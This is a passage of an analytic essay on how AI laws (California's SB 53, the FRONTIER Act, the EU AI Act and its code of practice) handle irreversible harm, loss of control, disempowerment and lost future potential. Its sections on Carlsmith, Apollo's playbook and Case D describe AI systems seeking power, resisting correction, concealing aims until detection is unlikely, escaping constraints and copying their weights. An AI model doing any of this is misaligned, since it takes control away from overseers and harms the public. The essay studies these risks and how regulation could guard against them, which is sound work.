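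Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is a low threshold, since nobody has to prove that the damage will occur. But the principle obliges very little. The declaration isn't a treaty, it addresses states and not companies, and it doesn't say how strong the evidence of a threat must be. San Francisco has adopted a similar rule that also covers damage to people, though only the city has to follow it.

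In 2021, an independent panel of lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation proposed ecocide as a new crime for the International Criminal Court. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone committed unlawful or wanton acts knowing that the acts were substantially likely to cause "severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment". Damage is long-term if it is irreversible or if nature can't repair it "within a reasonable period of time".

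The panel's definition handles permanence more cleverly than the other rules do. Although the trial would come after the act, the prosecutor wouldn't have to show that the damage was irreversible or even that it occurred, only that it was substantially likely when the defendant acted and that the defendant knew this. Damage that would not recover within a reasonable period also counts, so nobody has to prove that it would last forever. However, the knowledge requirement is strict, and a developer who honestly thought disaster improbable would not meet it. The court's member states would also have to adopt the crime, as Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally asked them to do in 2024.

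### Sunstein on keeping options open

These rules all treat irreversible harm as a reason for extra care. Sunstein asks why. One answer is that irreversibility is just part of how serious a harm is, since a lasting injury is worse than a brief one. He thinks this is true but not very informative. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but it doesn't call for a special principle.

He finds a more distinctive answer in economics. In a 1974 paper, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined authorities who had to decide whether to log a redwood forest before they knew what it was worth as wilderness. They showed that waiting can be the better choice. In an example with invented numbers, logging now would earn $100 million. The wilderness is equally likely to be worth $180 million or nothing, and a study next year will show which. Waiting for the study would cut the logging revenue to $95 million.

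```
Log now:                          $100 million
Preserve forever:  0.5 × 180    =  $90 million
Wait, then choose: 0.5 × 180
                 + 0.5 × 95     = $137.5 million
```

Waiting is worth $37.5 million more than logging now, because the authorities can use what they learn. Economists call this option value. Someone who compared only logging and preserving would miss it and choose to log. Option value exists only if the decision-makers are uncertain, expect to learn more, and cannot undo at least one of the choices. Posner used the same reasoning to argue for early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, which he described as buying an option to slow warming more cheaply later.

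Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. He pairs it with a principle for catastrophes, which recommends special precautions against the worst case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) justifies this second principle partly on the grounds that people sometimes don't grasp the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later.

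Sunstein himself raises the best objection to this reasoning, which is that precaution can be irreversible too. Money spent on pollution controls can't be recovered. Cutting the use of coal may increase the use of nuclear power, which has irreversible dangers. In the logging example, suppose the only sawmill will close unless it gets timber this year. Waiting then means never logging, so waiting is worth $90 million, and the authorities should log now. Fisher himself wrote of climate change that, in the abstract, it isn't clear whether uncertainty and irreversibility favor acting sooner or later. The answer depends on how large and how likely the losses are on each side.

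Delaying AI development would also do irreversible harm. If advanced AI would have produced a new cancer drug, some patients would die during the delay. But people could still reconsider the delay the next year, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. The option argument therefore seems to favor precautions that people can later withdraw. It gives much less support to a permanent worldwide ban, especially one that needed a permanent world police force, since humanity might never recover from that either.

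Another objection is that future generations will probably be richer and know more, so poorer people today shouldn't pay to solve their problems. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument about climate change. The argument is reasonable for a problem that gets a little worse each decade, but it can't justify ignoring a risk of extinction or permanent collapse, because it holds only if those richer generations exist.

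Sunstein also thinks flexibility is sometimes the wrong goal. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would choose badly when he heard the Sirens. Regulators who expect pressure from industry might likewise give up options in advance, for example by committing to stop a project if a test goes badly.

Sunstein's other account of irreversibility concerns what kind of thing is lost. People who mourn an extinct species of tiger think that something unique and irreplaceable is gone, not that a sum of money is missing. Sunstein adds that this doesn't make the tiger infinitely valuable, since people spend limited amounts on conservation all the time. He thinks option value best fits climate change and uniqueness best fits the extinction of species. Human extinction would involve both. However, he concedes that uniqueness is hard to turn into a rule, because it helps regulators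 think about a loss but not decide how much to spend on preventing it.

### What the European AI rules say

The EU AI Act's definitions, set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, include four kinds of "serious incident" that some AI companies must report. One is a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The others, which don't have to be irreversible, are death or serious harm to health, breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Act's separate definition of systemic risk doesn't mention reversibility.

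The requirement that a disruption be "serious and irreversible" is stricter than the Rio Declaration's "serious or irreversible". A national power cut that ends after three days is serious, but it doesn't qualify as an infrastructure incident unless something about it is irreversible. If a patient died because of it, the company would have to report the death instead.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in medicine or hiring, explains what "irreversible" means here. Relevant signs include:

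- a need to rebuild physical infrastructure, or the destruction of specialized equipment that isn't readily available;
- contamination of water, soil or air;
- the loss of essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore;
- the disabling of a critical point in a network, such as a power substation, that would take years to repair or replace.

Engineers could fix most of these eventually, though a new substation might take three years. The Commission is therefore using "irreversible" to mean slow and expensive to reverse. Sunstein anticipated something like this when he suggested that reversibility is a matter of cost and not a clear line. The draft's meaning is useful because, on the day a transformer burns out, a grid operator knows how long a replacement will take to arrive.

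Companies have only two days to report this kind of incident, compared with ten for a death. If it isn't clear by then whether the disruption is irreversible, the draft says the company should file an initial report anyway. A mistaken report does little harm because it only wastes some officials' time, but a rule that shut a company down on the same evidence would be much harder to defend.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report, and the voluntary 2025 code of practice shows one way to meet it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. They must report when they reasonably suspect that their model caused the disruption, but the timeline doesn't specify what to do when they only suspect that the disruption is irreversible.

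The code also uses reversibility when companies decide which dangers to examine before they release a model. Chin lists six characteristics for them to consider. The risk may be specific to advanced capabilities, have a significant impact, develop at high speed, compound or cascade, be "difficult or impossible to reverse", or have an asymmetric impact. The reversibility criterion comes closest to the concern of the existential-risk writers, because it applies in advance and has no casualty figure. But it puts a costly cleanup in the same category as an unrecoverable state, and it is only one consideration among several. The company makes the first judgement, and the European AI Office sees its reasoning in a report. The code also commits companies to the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet assess fully, and tells them to take current trends in research and adoption into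 account.

### Apollo Research's scale

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tries to measure how lasting a loss of control over AI would be. It starts from the fact that official definitions differ on whether the loss has to be hard to reverse. The European code defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a survey by experts from many countries, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A coding assistant that wiped a company's database against instructions arguably meets the European definition, but it doesn't meet the report's, because regaining control was simple.

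The researchers sort losses of control into three degrees by severity, meaning how many people are affected and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. A deviation causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A strict loss of control causes maximally severe and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

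In this scheme, a harm can be irreversible without being persistent. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a line of dominoes halfway, which leaves the fallen ones down. If an AI system killed half of humanity in a week and engineers then switched it off, the harm would score low on persistence under a literal reading of the definition, although the 4 billion deaths would be irreversible and the resulting collapse might be too.

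The measurements blur the distinction further. Out of 130 works, the team found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They used that one estimate for both axes, arguing that harms that are harder to interrupt last longer and so cost more. As a result, persistence adds no information to the graph. Their scale runs from 0 at $1 to 100 at $550 trillion, which stands for extinction, and it is logarithmic:

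```
score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(550 trillion)
```

The line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. It comes from a US government threshold for national-level events, adjusted for inflation, and is close to California's $1 billion, which scores 61. If the deaths of half of humanity cost half as much as extinction, Case C, in which the survivors rebuild, scores 98. That is only two points below extinction, and error in the estimates could easily exceed that gap. The scale is good at separating a data breach from a pandemic, but because it is based on dollars, it can't show the difference between recovery and extinction, which matters most to Bostrom and Ord.

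Stix and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that economic impact may not be a perfect proxy, that their boundaries aren't exact, and that they found no numerical version of existential catastrophe in the literature. They also leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain.

### Forecasting recovery

A company or a regulator can partly apply "persistent", in Apollo's sense, before any harm occurs. Engineers can test whether they are able to shut a system down, how many copies of it exist, and how long it takes to cut off its access to a power grid. "No clear path to regaining control" can be applied in a similar way, since it depends on whether anyone can describe a path now, not on whether someone will find one in a hundred years. But these tests measure whether people can stop the harm. They don't show whether it would be "beyond recovery within a stated time", because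 a harm stopped too late may still be permanent.

A stated recovery period, say 50 years, can't miss a permanent loss, because anything that humanity never recovers from is also something it doesn't recover from within 50 years. It can only err by including losses that aren't permanent. If the survivors in Case C take 80 years to rebuild, the collapse counts as beyond recovery although it wasn't existential. That error would be acceptable in a law that only required companies to plan for such events, because Case C deserves a plan anyway.

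The period also makes the claim provable eventually, but waiting 50 years to establish that a company broke the law would be pointless, so the period is useful only if someone can forecast the result. For a substation, an assessor can use the manufacturer's delivery schedule. For a civilization, Sienicki and Sienicki say an assessor would have to identify which functions matter, measure how much of each had been lost, and specify how much restoration would be enough. There is no agreed way to do any of this, and no past collapse of a global industrial society to check a forecast against. Two honest experts could therefore put the chance of recovery from the same event at 20 percent and 90 percent.

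The required probability then matters as much as the length of the period. Winter's "likely" and the ecocide panel's "substantial likelihood" would both exclude a 1 in 10,000 chance that nobody recovers. Rio's "threat" might include it, but Rio requires almost nothing of anyone. A company that had to plan only for harms that were probably irreversible could also fairly argue that people live in many places, so some would probably survive and rebuild. Adding irreversibility as an extra condition, as the EU did for infrastructure, could therefore make an AI law cover less than a threshold of 50 deaths alone does now.

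## Permanent disempowerment

Permanent disempowerment, the third endpoint that Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish, can occur without any damage. It requires people to lose both their influence over their collective future and any realistic way to regain it. A country that loses control of its government for ten years and then recovers it has been disempowered, but not permanently.

People can have this kind of influence without supervising every machine or understanding every component. It is a practical ability, so formal authority can outlast it. For example, a parliament could keep passing laws long after its votes had stopped affecting what happened.

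Disempowerment differs from extinction in that humanity survives but loses its influence. Dictatorship is harder to separate from disempowerment, because it too takes influence away from nearly everyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states have so far needed people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders or join a coup. A dictator whose soldiers, police and officials were all machines would not face that risk, so the dictatorship could become permanent.

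Ordinary dependence on machines differs from permanent disempowerment because people can still change the arrangement. A modern city would be in serious trouble after a week without electricity, but its residents can replace the company that runs the grid or change the rules it follows.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The most explicit argument that AI systems might take power appears in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion; that make plans and carry them out; and that understand fairly accurately what they would achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

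All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each assumes that the ones before it are true. The percentages are his original estimates:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65 percent).
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40 percent).
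4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with a high impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage between them (65 percent).
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40 percent).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

```
0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05
```

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent. He calls the numbers highly unstable. For example, raising only premises 3 and 5 from 40 to 60 percent increases the original total from about 5 percent to about 12 percent.

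The argument assumes that money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any objective, so a capable system whose objective is slightly wrong has a reason to acquire them and to resist correction. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises as claims that are easier to test, such as the claim that AI systems will know that they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or deployment.

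The step from premise 4 to premise 5 matters most for the statutes. The $1 trillion in premise 4 is 1,000 times California's threshold for property damage, yet Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that humanity would avoid disempowerment after harm on that scale. He expected serious failures to provoke responses such as product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents, for example, contributed to large cuts in nuclear power use in countries like the United States.

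He also explains how correction could fail. Capabilities might improve too fast for anyone to learn from early accidents. Safer methods might cost more, putting careful companies at a disadvantage. A system with long-term objectives might behave well for years after deployment because seeking power openly wasn't yet worth the risk of detection. A law based on deaths and financial damage would be especially poorly suited to this last possibility, since there would be almost no harm to measure until it was too late.

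Premise 6 has the highest probability, but some people reject it. If the AI systems that took over went on to create something wonderful, losing power to them might not be a catastrophe. This could happen if all sufficiently intelligent minds came to share the right objectives. Carlsmith finds that implausible, because a program designed to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. He takes other grounds for optimism more seriously, including the possibility that the systems would be conscious and have good lives. His main reply is that his concern is disempowerment humans didn't intend. Sharing power with AI may turn out to be right, but he wants people to choose it knowingly. This is a good answer for Case D, in which an AI system or a small group using one seizes power over the world. It is less clear for Case E, in which people hand over decisions step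 by step, because they choose each step and only the result is unintended.

### Disempowerment without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They think economies, cultures and governments serve human interests reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, buying, striking and boycotting. Institutions also need human work and thought to function, so they can't neglect people too badly. AI could remove that need, and people's deliberate control would then weaken too.

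People can buy coffee because they earn money, and growers, shippers and baristas supply it because they want to earn money too. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of US GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would produce for whoever had the money. Companies would adopt AI because rivals with less human oversight would make decisions faster and more cheaply. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so workers might take the early gains as good news.

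Their account of culture starts from the fact that ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them. An ideology that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to each other's material would remove that limit. A small early example is Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Companies trained later models on data that included news stories about Sydney, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behavior in some of those models. The harm was slight, but the behavior spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

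States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, and that dependence helped push governments to provide schools and extend the vote. Some governments that live on oil revenue are less responsive to their citizens because they depend on them less. A government that taxed AI profits and used automated police would need its citizens even less. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law was.

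Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through shares or a basic income, but have almost no say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential.

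One objection is that these institutions can keep one another in check. For example, if wages disappeared, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The reply is that this would replace lost wages but make citizens depend on the state just when the state had stopped depending on them. Companies would also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion against any limits on AI.

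The theory's weakest claim is probably that political power depends on economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A defender of the theory can answer that pensioners and Norwegians live in states that still need human workers, police and soldiers. Every known state has needed at least some of them, so history can't settle the question.

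### One decisive event or many small ones

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". These disruptions include disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses, which researchers usually treat as social problems separate from existential risk.

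Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's statement that a catastrophe is "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that together are bad. This is close to the single-incident requirement in American statutes, although Ord's remarks on climate change show that he also allows for slow catastrophes.

The accumulative hypothesis ends in an event that may have little to do with AI. Suppose years of AI-driven fraud and disinformation have left a country's banks and public trust fragile, and then an ordinary storm starts a collapse that kills thousands. A lawyer could identify the storm as the single incident, but SB 53 requires the harm to arise from an incident in which a frontier model does one of the listed things, so the years of weakening wouldn't count. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version with no such event, in which the economy may never stop growing.

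*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both accounts, noting that the gradual scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while human influence declines. This seems to be a problem for Kasirzadeh, because a society with failing markets and institutions might also stop building data centers. Kulveit and colleagues avoid the problem by describing a growing economy, but they still have to explain why the public would let the process continue. Their answer is that economic and political pressures reinforce each other, which is plausible but hard to test in advance.

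Sienicki and Sienicki divide the gradual path into four stages: people transfer important authority to AI, their influence erodes, they lose the means of restoring it, and the loss becomes permanent. They say that each stage needs its own argument, and that delegation alone does not prove the loss will be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues explain the third stage by arguing that a state with automated surveillance and police could stop a revolt before it began. But nobody has direct evidence that such a state would last forever.

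### Case D under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

In Case D, few people die. In the first version, an AI system takes power on its own. SB 53 lists evading the control of a developer or user as a cause, so the takeover meets that element. But evasion doesn't count as harm, so the incident must still exceed the casualty or property threshold. If 30 people die and nothing valuable is destroyed or stolen, the takeover falls outside the definition.

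The property threshold is easier to meet than it first appears, because the definition covers loss of property as well as damage. A system that stole $1 billion while taking over would qualify, and it is hard to imagine a world takeover without large thefts. But Carlsmith points out that a system could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. Customers who pay for a useful service haven't lost property in any ordinary sense, and a system could win over voters and officials without taking anything from them. If it gained power through thousands of separate transactions, it would also be hard to identify the single incident the definition requires.

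The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the same result. In September it was with the Energy and Commerce Committee, and its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

This gap is narrower before a takeover than after one, because companies apply the definition to what a model might do, and a model that could take over the world quietly could probably do so violently too. The company would have to plan for the violent version if it considered that risk material. Many of its precautions, such as testing the model for deception and keeping the ability to shut it down, would also protect against the quiet version. The definition fails when a company honestly concludes that its model might gain enormous influence, but only through trade and persuasion, because nothing in SB 53 would require it to plan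 for that.

The other version of Case D involves a small group whose AI system obeys it, and SB 53 covers it less well. An obedient model isn't evading its user's control. Even if the group stole the model, the model arguably didn't evade its developer's control, because the thieves took it. The clause on cyberattacks and crimes doesn't apply either, because the group supervises everything. Unless the model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, SB 53 wouldn't cover a coup carried out with hacking and forged military orders, even if thousands of people died. The FRONTIER Act might cover that coup, since its list of causes includes help with cyber weapons. But both texts exclude lawful federal government activity, so a group in federal office might fall outside the definition if it acted within its legal powers.

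### When a developer has to report losing control

The reporting rules cover some dangers that the definition of catastrophic risk misses. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone is hurt. The FRONTIER Act would drop that condition and give developers 72 hours to report once they know enough to reasonably believe that a loss of control has occurred.

The L.A. Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) describes how an OpenAI system broke free of its constraints in July and committed what might be "a string of white-collar felonies if it were human". The FRONTIER Act would require a report of such an incident even if nobody were hurt, provided it counts as a loss of control. SB 53's separate rule on deceptive models doesn't require an injury either, but it does require an increased catastrophic risk, so the thresholds of 50 deaths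 and $1 billion still apply. A model that deceived its developer to gain influence peacefully might not meet that condition.

Neither text defines "loss of control". The term arguably covers both an AI office assistant that ignores a stop instruction for ten seconds and a system that copies itself to servers around the world. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that misjudged what counts could be fined up to $1 million a day. Cautious companies would probably report too much, which is tolerable when it only means some extra paperwork.

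A report doesn't by itself allow the government to stop the model. The Secretary of Commerce can issue emergency orders only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, which is defined by the same thresholds. If a model had escaped onto the internet, the Secretary could probably find a risk of more than 50 deaths. It would be harder to justify an order against a model that was only winning favor with legislators.

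The EU's voluntary code of practice treats loss of control as a danger in its own right. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) names possible sources, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. The description doesn't mention deaths or financial losses. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, companies must repeat their assessments and safeguards until the risk is acceptable.

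The European description would clearly cover an AI system that seized power without killing anyone, but not a small group that seized power using an obedient system, because the group could still direct, modify and shut down its model. The code's other listed risks, such as cyber offence and harmful manipulation, might cover what the group did. Losing control of a model is not one of the AI Act's four kinds of reportable serious incident. A company would have to report a harmless loss of control only if it qualified in some other way, for instance as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code if the model had copied its own weights to an outside server.

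### Case E under the same texts

Suppose that in Case E the handover takes 30 years. Companies let AI systems choose suppliers, then staff, then strategy. Ministries use them to draft rules and later to decide individual cases. Eventually nobody knows how to run these institutions without them. Four elements of the American definition fail:

- Single incident: Chin characterizes gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. Whatever date a lawyer chose, only something minor would have happened on it.
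- Listed cause: nobody builds a weapon, no model escapes, and no conduct amounts to a listed crime. Managers still sign the decisions. A court might say that signing something one doesn't understand isn't meaningful oversight, but the clause on unsupervised conduct applies only to cyberattacks and a few crimes.
- Responsible developer: the six cases assume that a frontier model contributed materially, but in a real handover this would be very hard to show for any one company. Dozens of developers would supply the systems, and if one withdrew its product, customers would switch to another.
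- Loss: people lose jobs, skills and any real say in how they are governed. Those losses aren't deaths, injuries or damage to property. The owner of a company that AI runs still owns it.

These failures are independent, so removing the single-incident requirement wouldn't bring Case E within the definition. Absolute disempowerment could eventually kill people who couldn't afford food or heating, but those deaths would occur over years in many places, and a court would have trouble attributing them to a particular model.

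Reports of lost control don't help in Case E, because nobody has to lose control of any particular model. The European description has the same weakness. Engineers might be able to switch off each system at any time, even though society could no longer function if they did. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society's institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions.

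Lawmakers have a reasonable argument for leaving Case E out of a law about developers. Chin concludes that much of this risk would have to be managed downstream, where people integrate AI into society and make sure that those it displaces can still meet their needs. A developer can test whether a model will help make a nerve agent, but not whether a country will lose the ability to govern itself. European companies and regulators, however, have an opportunity that American ones lack to address this risk. CSET notes that signatories must also identify other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and a company could choose to include gradual disempowerment among them.

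### What other law already protects

A defender of SB 53 could argue that it doesn't need to protect self-government, because older laws already do. This argument is most convincing when a small group tries to seize power. US law punishes treason, insurrection and seditious conspiracy, and the police can act on a plot before it succeeds. But seditious conspiracy requires two or more people to agree to use force, and a coup by bribery and persuasion might not involve force. Like any law, these would also be useless once the plotters controlled the courts.

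These crimes don't fit an AI system that acts without human conspirators. Treason requires a person who owes allegiance to the United States, and conspiracy requires an agreement between people. Developers who neither knew of nor intended the takeover would not be guilty of either crime. SB 53 avoids this problem for murder, assault, extortion and theft by covering AI conduct that would be one of those crimes if a human had committed it. An insurrection, a bribe or a rigged election doesn't count unless it also involves one of the four. The corresponding clause in the vetoed SB 1047 was broad enough to include treason, a crime under California's Penal Code, but the bill would still have required mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

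The Constitution guarantees every state a republican form of government, but the Supreme Court held in *Luther v. Borden* (1849) that Congress must decide what this requires, and courts have rarely enforced the guarantee since. Most constitutional rights protect people against the government, not against private companies. Courts might well strike down a law that gave an AI system formal power to legislate, but they would have no obvious ground to intervene if members of Congress voted for whatever an AI system drafted.

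Company law has a similar weakness. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires corporate directors to be natural persons, so an AI system can't sit on the board, but the directors can follow its advice every time. Federal election law restricts campaign contributions and forbids foreign nationals to make them, but an AI system would normally act through a person or a company. Since *Citizens United* (2010), a company may spend unlimited amounts on its own political messages if it doesn't coordinate them with a candidate.

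Competition law limits private power, but it may not prevent economic disempowerment. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolization and agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), however, the Supreme Court distinguished unlawful monopolization from growth that results from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". In Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI displaces people largely because it is the superior product. Case E could also happen without a monopoly, since hundreds of competing companies could each automate their decisions.

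Together these laws protect the offices through which people govern themselves, which makes disempowerment less likely to be permanent. If a legislature can lawfully take back a power and officials would obey, people still have a realistic way to regain their influence. They lose it if the order depends on machines that won't carry it out, or on officials who can no longer do the work without those machines.

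## Lost potential and people not yet born

Much of the writing on existential risk is about losing the lives and achievements that would have followed if humanity had survived with its options open. No living person would suffer this loss, whereas laws that protect lives, property and elections cover things that living people have. Bostrom, Ord and Greaves all include this loss in their definitions. It is the only loss in Case F, where humanity lives on in comfort but under arrangements that rule out a far better future.

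### The argument from future lives

The argument that extinction would be much worse than the deaths it caused has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If humanity avoids extinction, an enormous number of people will probably live in the future.
2. Most of them will probably have lives worth living.
3. When a life worth living never happens, that is a loss, even though nobody exists to miss it.
4. A loss doesn't matter less because it happens later.
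5. So the lives that extinction would prevent matter far more than the deaths it would cause, and even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal.

The numbers in premise 1 come from arithmetic. A population of 8 billion whose members live to 80 needs about 100 million births a year to stay the same size. Mammal species typically last about a million years. If humanity lasted another million years at its present size, 100 trillion more people would be born, or 12,500 for each person alive today. A 1 in 10,000 chance of immediate extinction would therefore mean 800,000 expected deaths and 10 billion fewer expected births.

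Premise 4 conflicts with ordinary economic practice. Agencies discount future benefits because money can earn interest and because later generations will probably be richer. These are good reasons to discount money. But applying a 7 percent rate to lives would make one death today count as much as about 750,000 deaths two hundred years from now, and few people would defend that.

Someone who doubts that more people are better than fewer can still accept a version of the argument that replaces lives with achievements in premise 3. Extinction would leave scientific questions unanswered and injustices uncorrected. A person could regret that without wanting the population to be as large as possible.

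### Whether failing to create people wrongs anyone

The most common objection is to premise 3. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that "we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On this view, a couple that decides not to have a child does not wrong anyone, because there is no child who could complain.

Most people think it would be wrong to create a child they knew would live for a few years in constant agony. If a possible person's misery is a reason not to create them, it is hard for this view to explain why a possible person's happiness is not a reason to create them.

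The philosopher John Broome raised a problem of consistency. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a decent life, or the same child with an excellent life. If adding a child is neutral, then having no child is exactly as good as the second option and exactly as good as the third. The second and third must then be equally good, but the excellent life is plainly better. A defender can reply that "neutral" means the options can't be compared, not that they are equal. That avoids the contradiction but leaves many choices without an answer.

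The opposite view, that every life worth living adds value, has its own problem. It implies that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than 10 billion people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and he never found a theory that avoided it without running into other problems. So neither side has a theory that a legislature could simply adopt.

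Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) suggests a way to count part of the loss without counting people who never exist. He imagines that everyone now alive will live out a normal life but no more children will be born. He thinks many activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would then seem pointless to the people doing them. If he is right, living people already depend on humanity having a future, and losing it would injure them. This seems true of many people, but this way of counting the loss only works when people know or care that the future is gone.

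### Case F

Case F needs more detail before anyone can apply a law to it. Suppose that governments, on the advice of a frontier AI model, agree to keep humanity on Earth and to stop any research that might disturb a comfortable way of life. Schools teach children to value the arrangement, and every generation, for as long as humanity lasts, freely votes to keep it. Nobody dies, gets hurt or loses property as a result, and people still govern themselves.

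Whether Case F is a catastrophe depends on one's theory of value. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible would call the loss almost total, because trillions of people might otherwise have lived elsewhere in the galaxy. Someone who cares most about knowledge would also think the loss very large. But someone who thinks the best life is a peaceful and contented one in a free community might regard Case F as humanity's greatest success. Bostrom would count it as permanent stagnation, though its citizens would reject technological maturity as a measure of success.

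Suppose we accept the larger estimate of the loss, and say that humanity's prospects were worth 100 units in expected value and that the arrangement guarantees a future worth 5. On Greaves's measure, the loss in Case F is then 95 percent as large as the loss from extinction. Under California's SB 53, Case F causes no deaths, injuries or property damage, since nobody owns wealth that humanity never creates, and it involves none of the listed causes. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader, but to apply it a regulator would have to find a negative effect on a society whose members are happy with it, by comparing that society with a future that never happened.

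### Standing and the non-identity problem

Courts usually require a victim, and Case F has none. To sue in an American federal court, a person must have standing, which requires an injury that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), two conservationists hoped to return to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see endangered animals but had no definite plans. The Supreme Court held that this did not show an imminent injury. Someone not yet born is even further from having one.

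This obstacle applies to lawsuits but not to every kind of law. The police can fine a driver for speeding on an empty road, and California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53 without finding anyone who was hurt. A legislature could therefore create a duty that protects the distant future, but it would have to decide what the duty requires.

People who will be born also pose a puzzle that Parfit called the non-identity problem. A government might use up cheap energy, so that people live better for a century and worse afterward. The policy also affects where people work, whom they marry and when they have children. Because each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, delaying conception by even a month usually leads to a different child. After two hundred years, perhaps nobody alive would have existed without the policy. If the people alive then have lives worth living, none of them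 can say that the policy made them worse off. Parfit thought that the policy's outcome could still be worse, even if it was worse for nobody in particular.

Courts have faced a small version of this problem in "wrongful life" cases, in which a disabled child sues a doctor for failing to give the parents a warning that would have led them not to have the child. In *Becker v. Schwartz* (1978), New York's highest court refused to compare an impaired life with no life, leaving that question to "the philosophers and the theologians". In *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982), California's Supreme Court let a deaf child recover the extra costs of her care but refused general damages for having been born.

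Human rights lawyers have a sensible answer to the non-identity problem. *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that duties can be owed to a class of people whose members nobody can name yet, such as the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180. If we can foresee that those residents will lack clean water unless we change what we do, it doesn't matter who they turn out to be.

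The answer works well for a poisoned river but badly for extinction, because a right that belongs to the members of a class can't protect against the class having no members. If humanity dies out in 2100, Mumbai will have no residents in 2180, so there will be nobody in that class to go without water or anything else.

### What constitutions and courts protect

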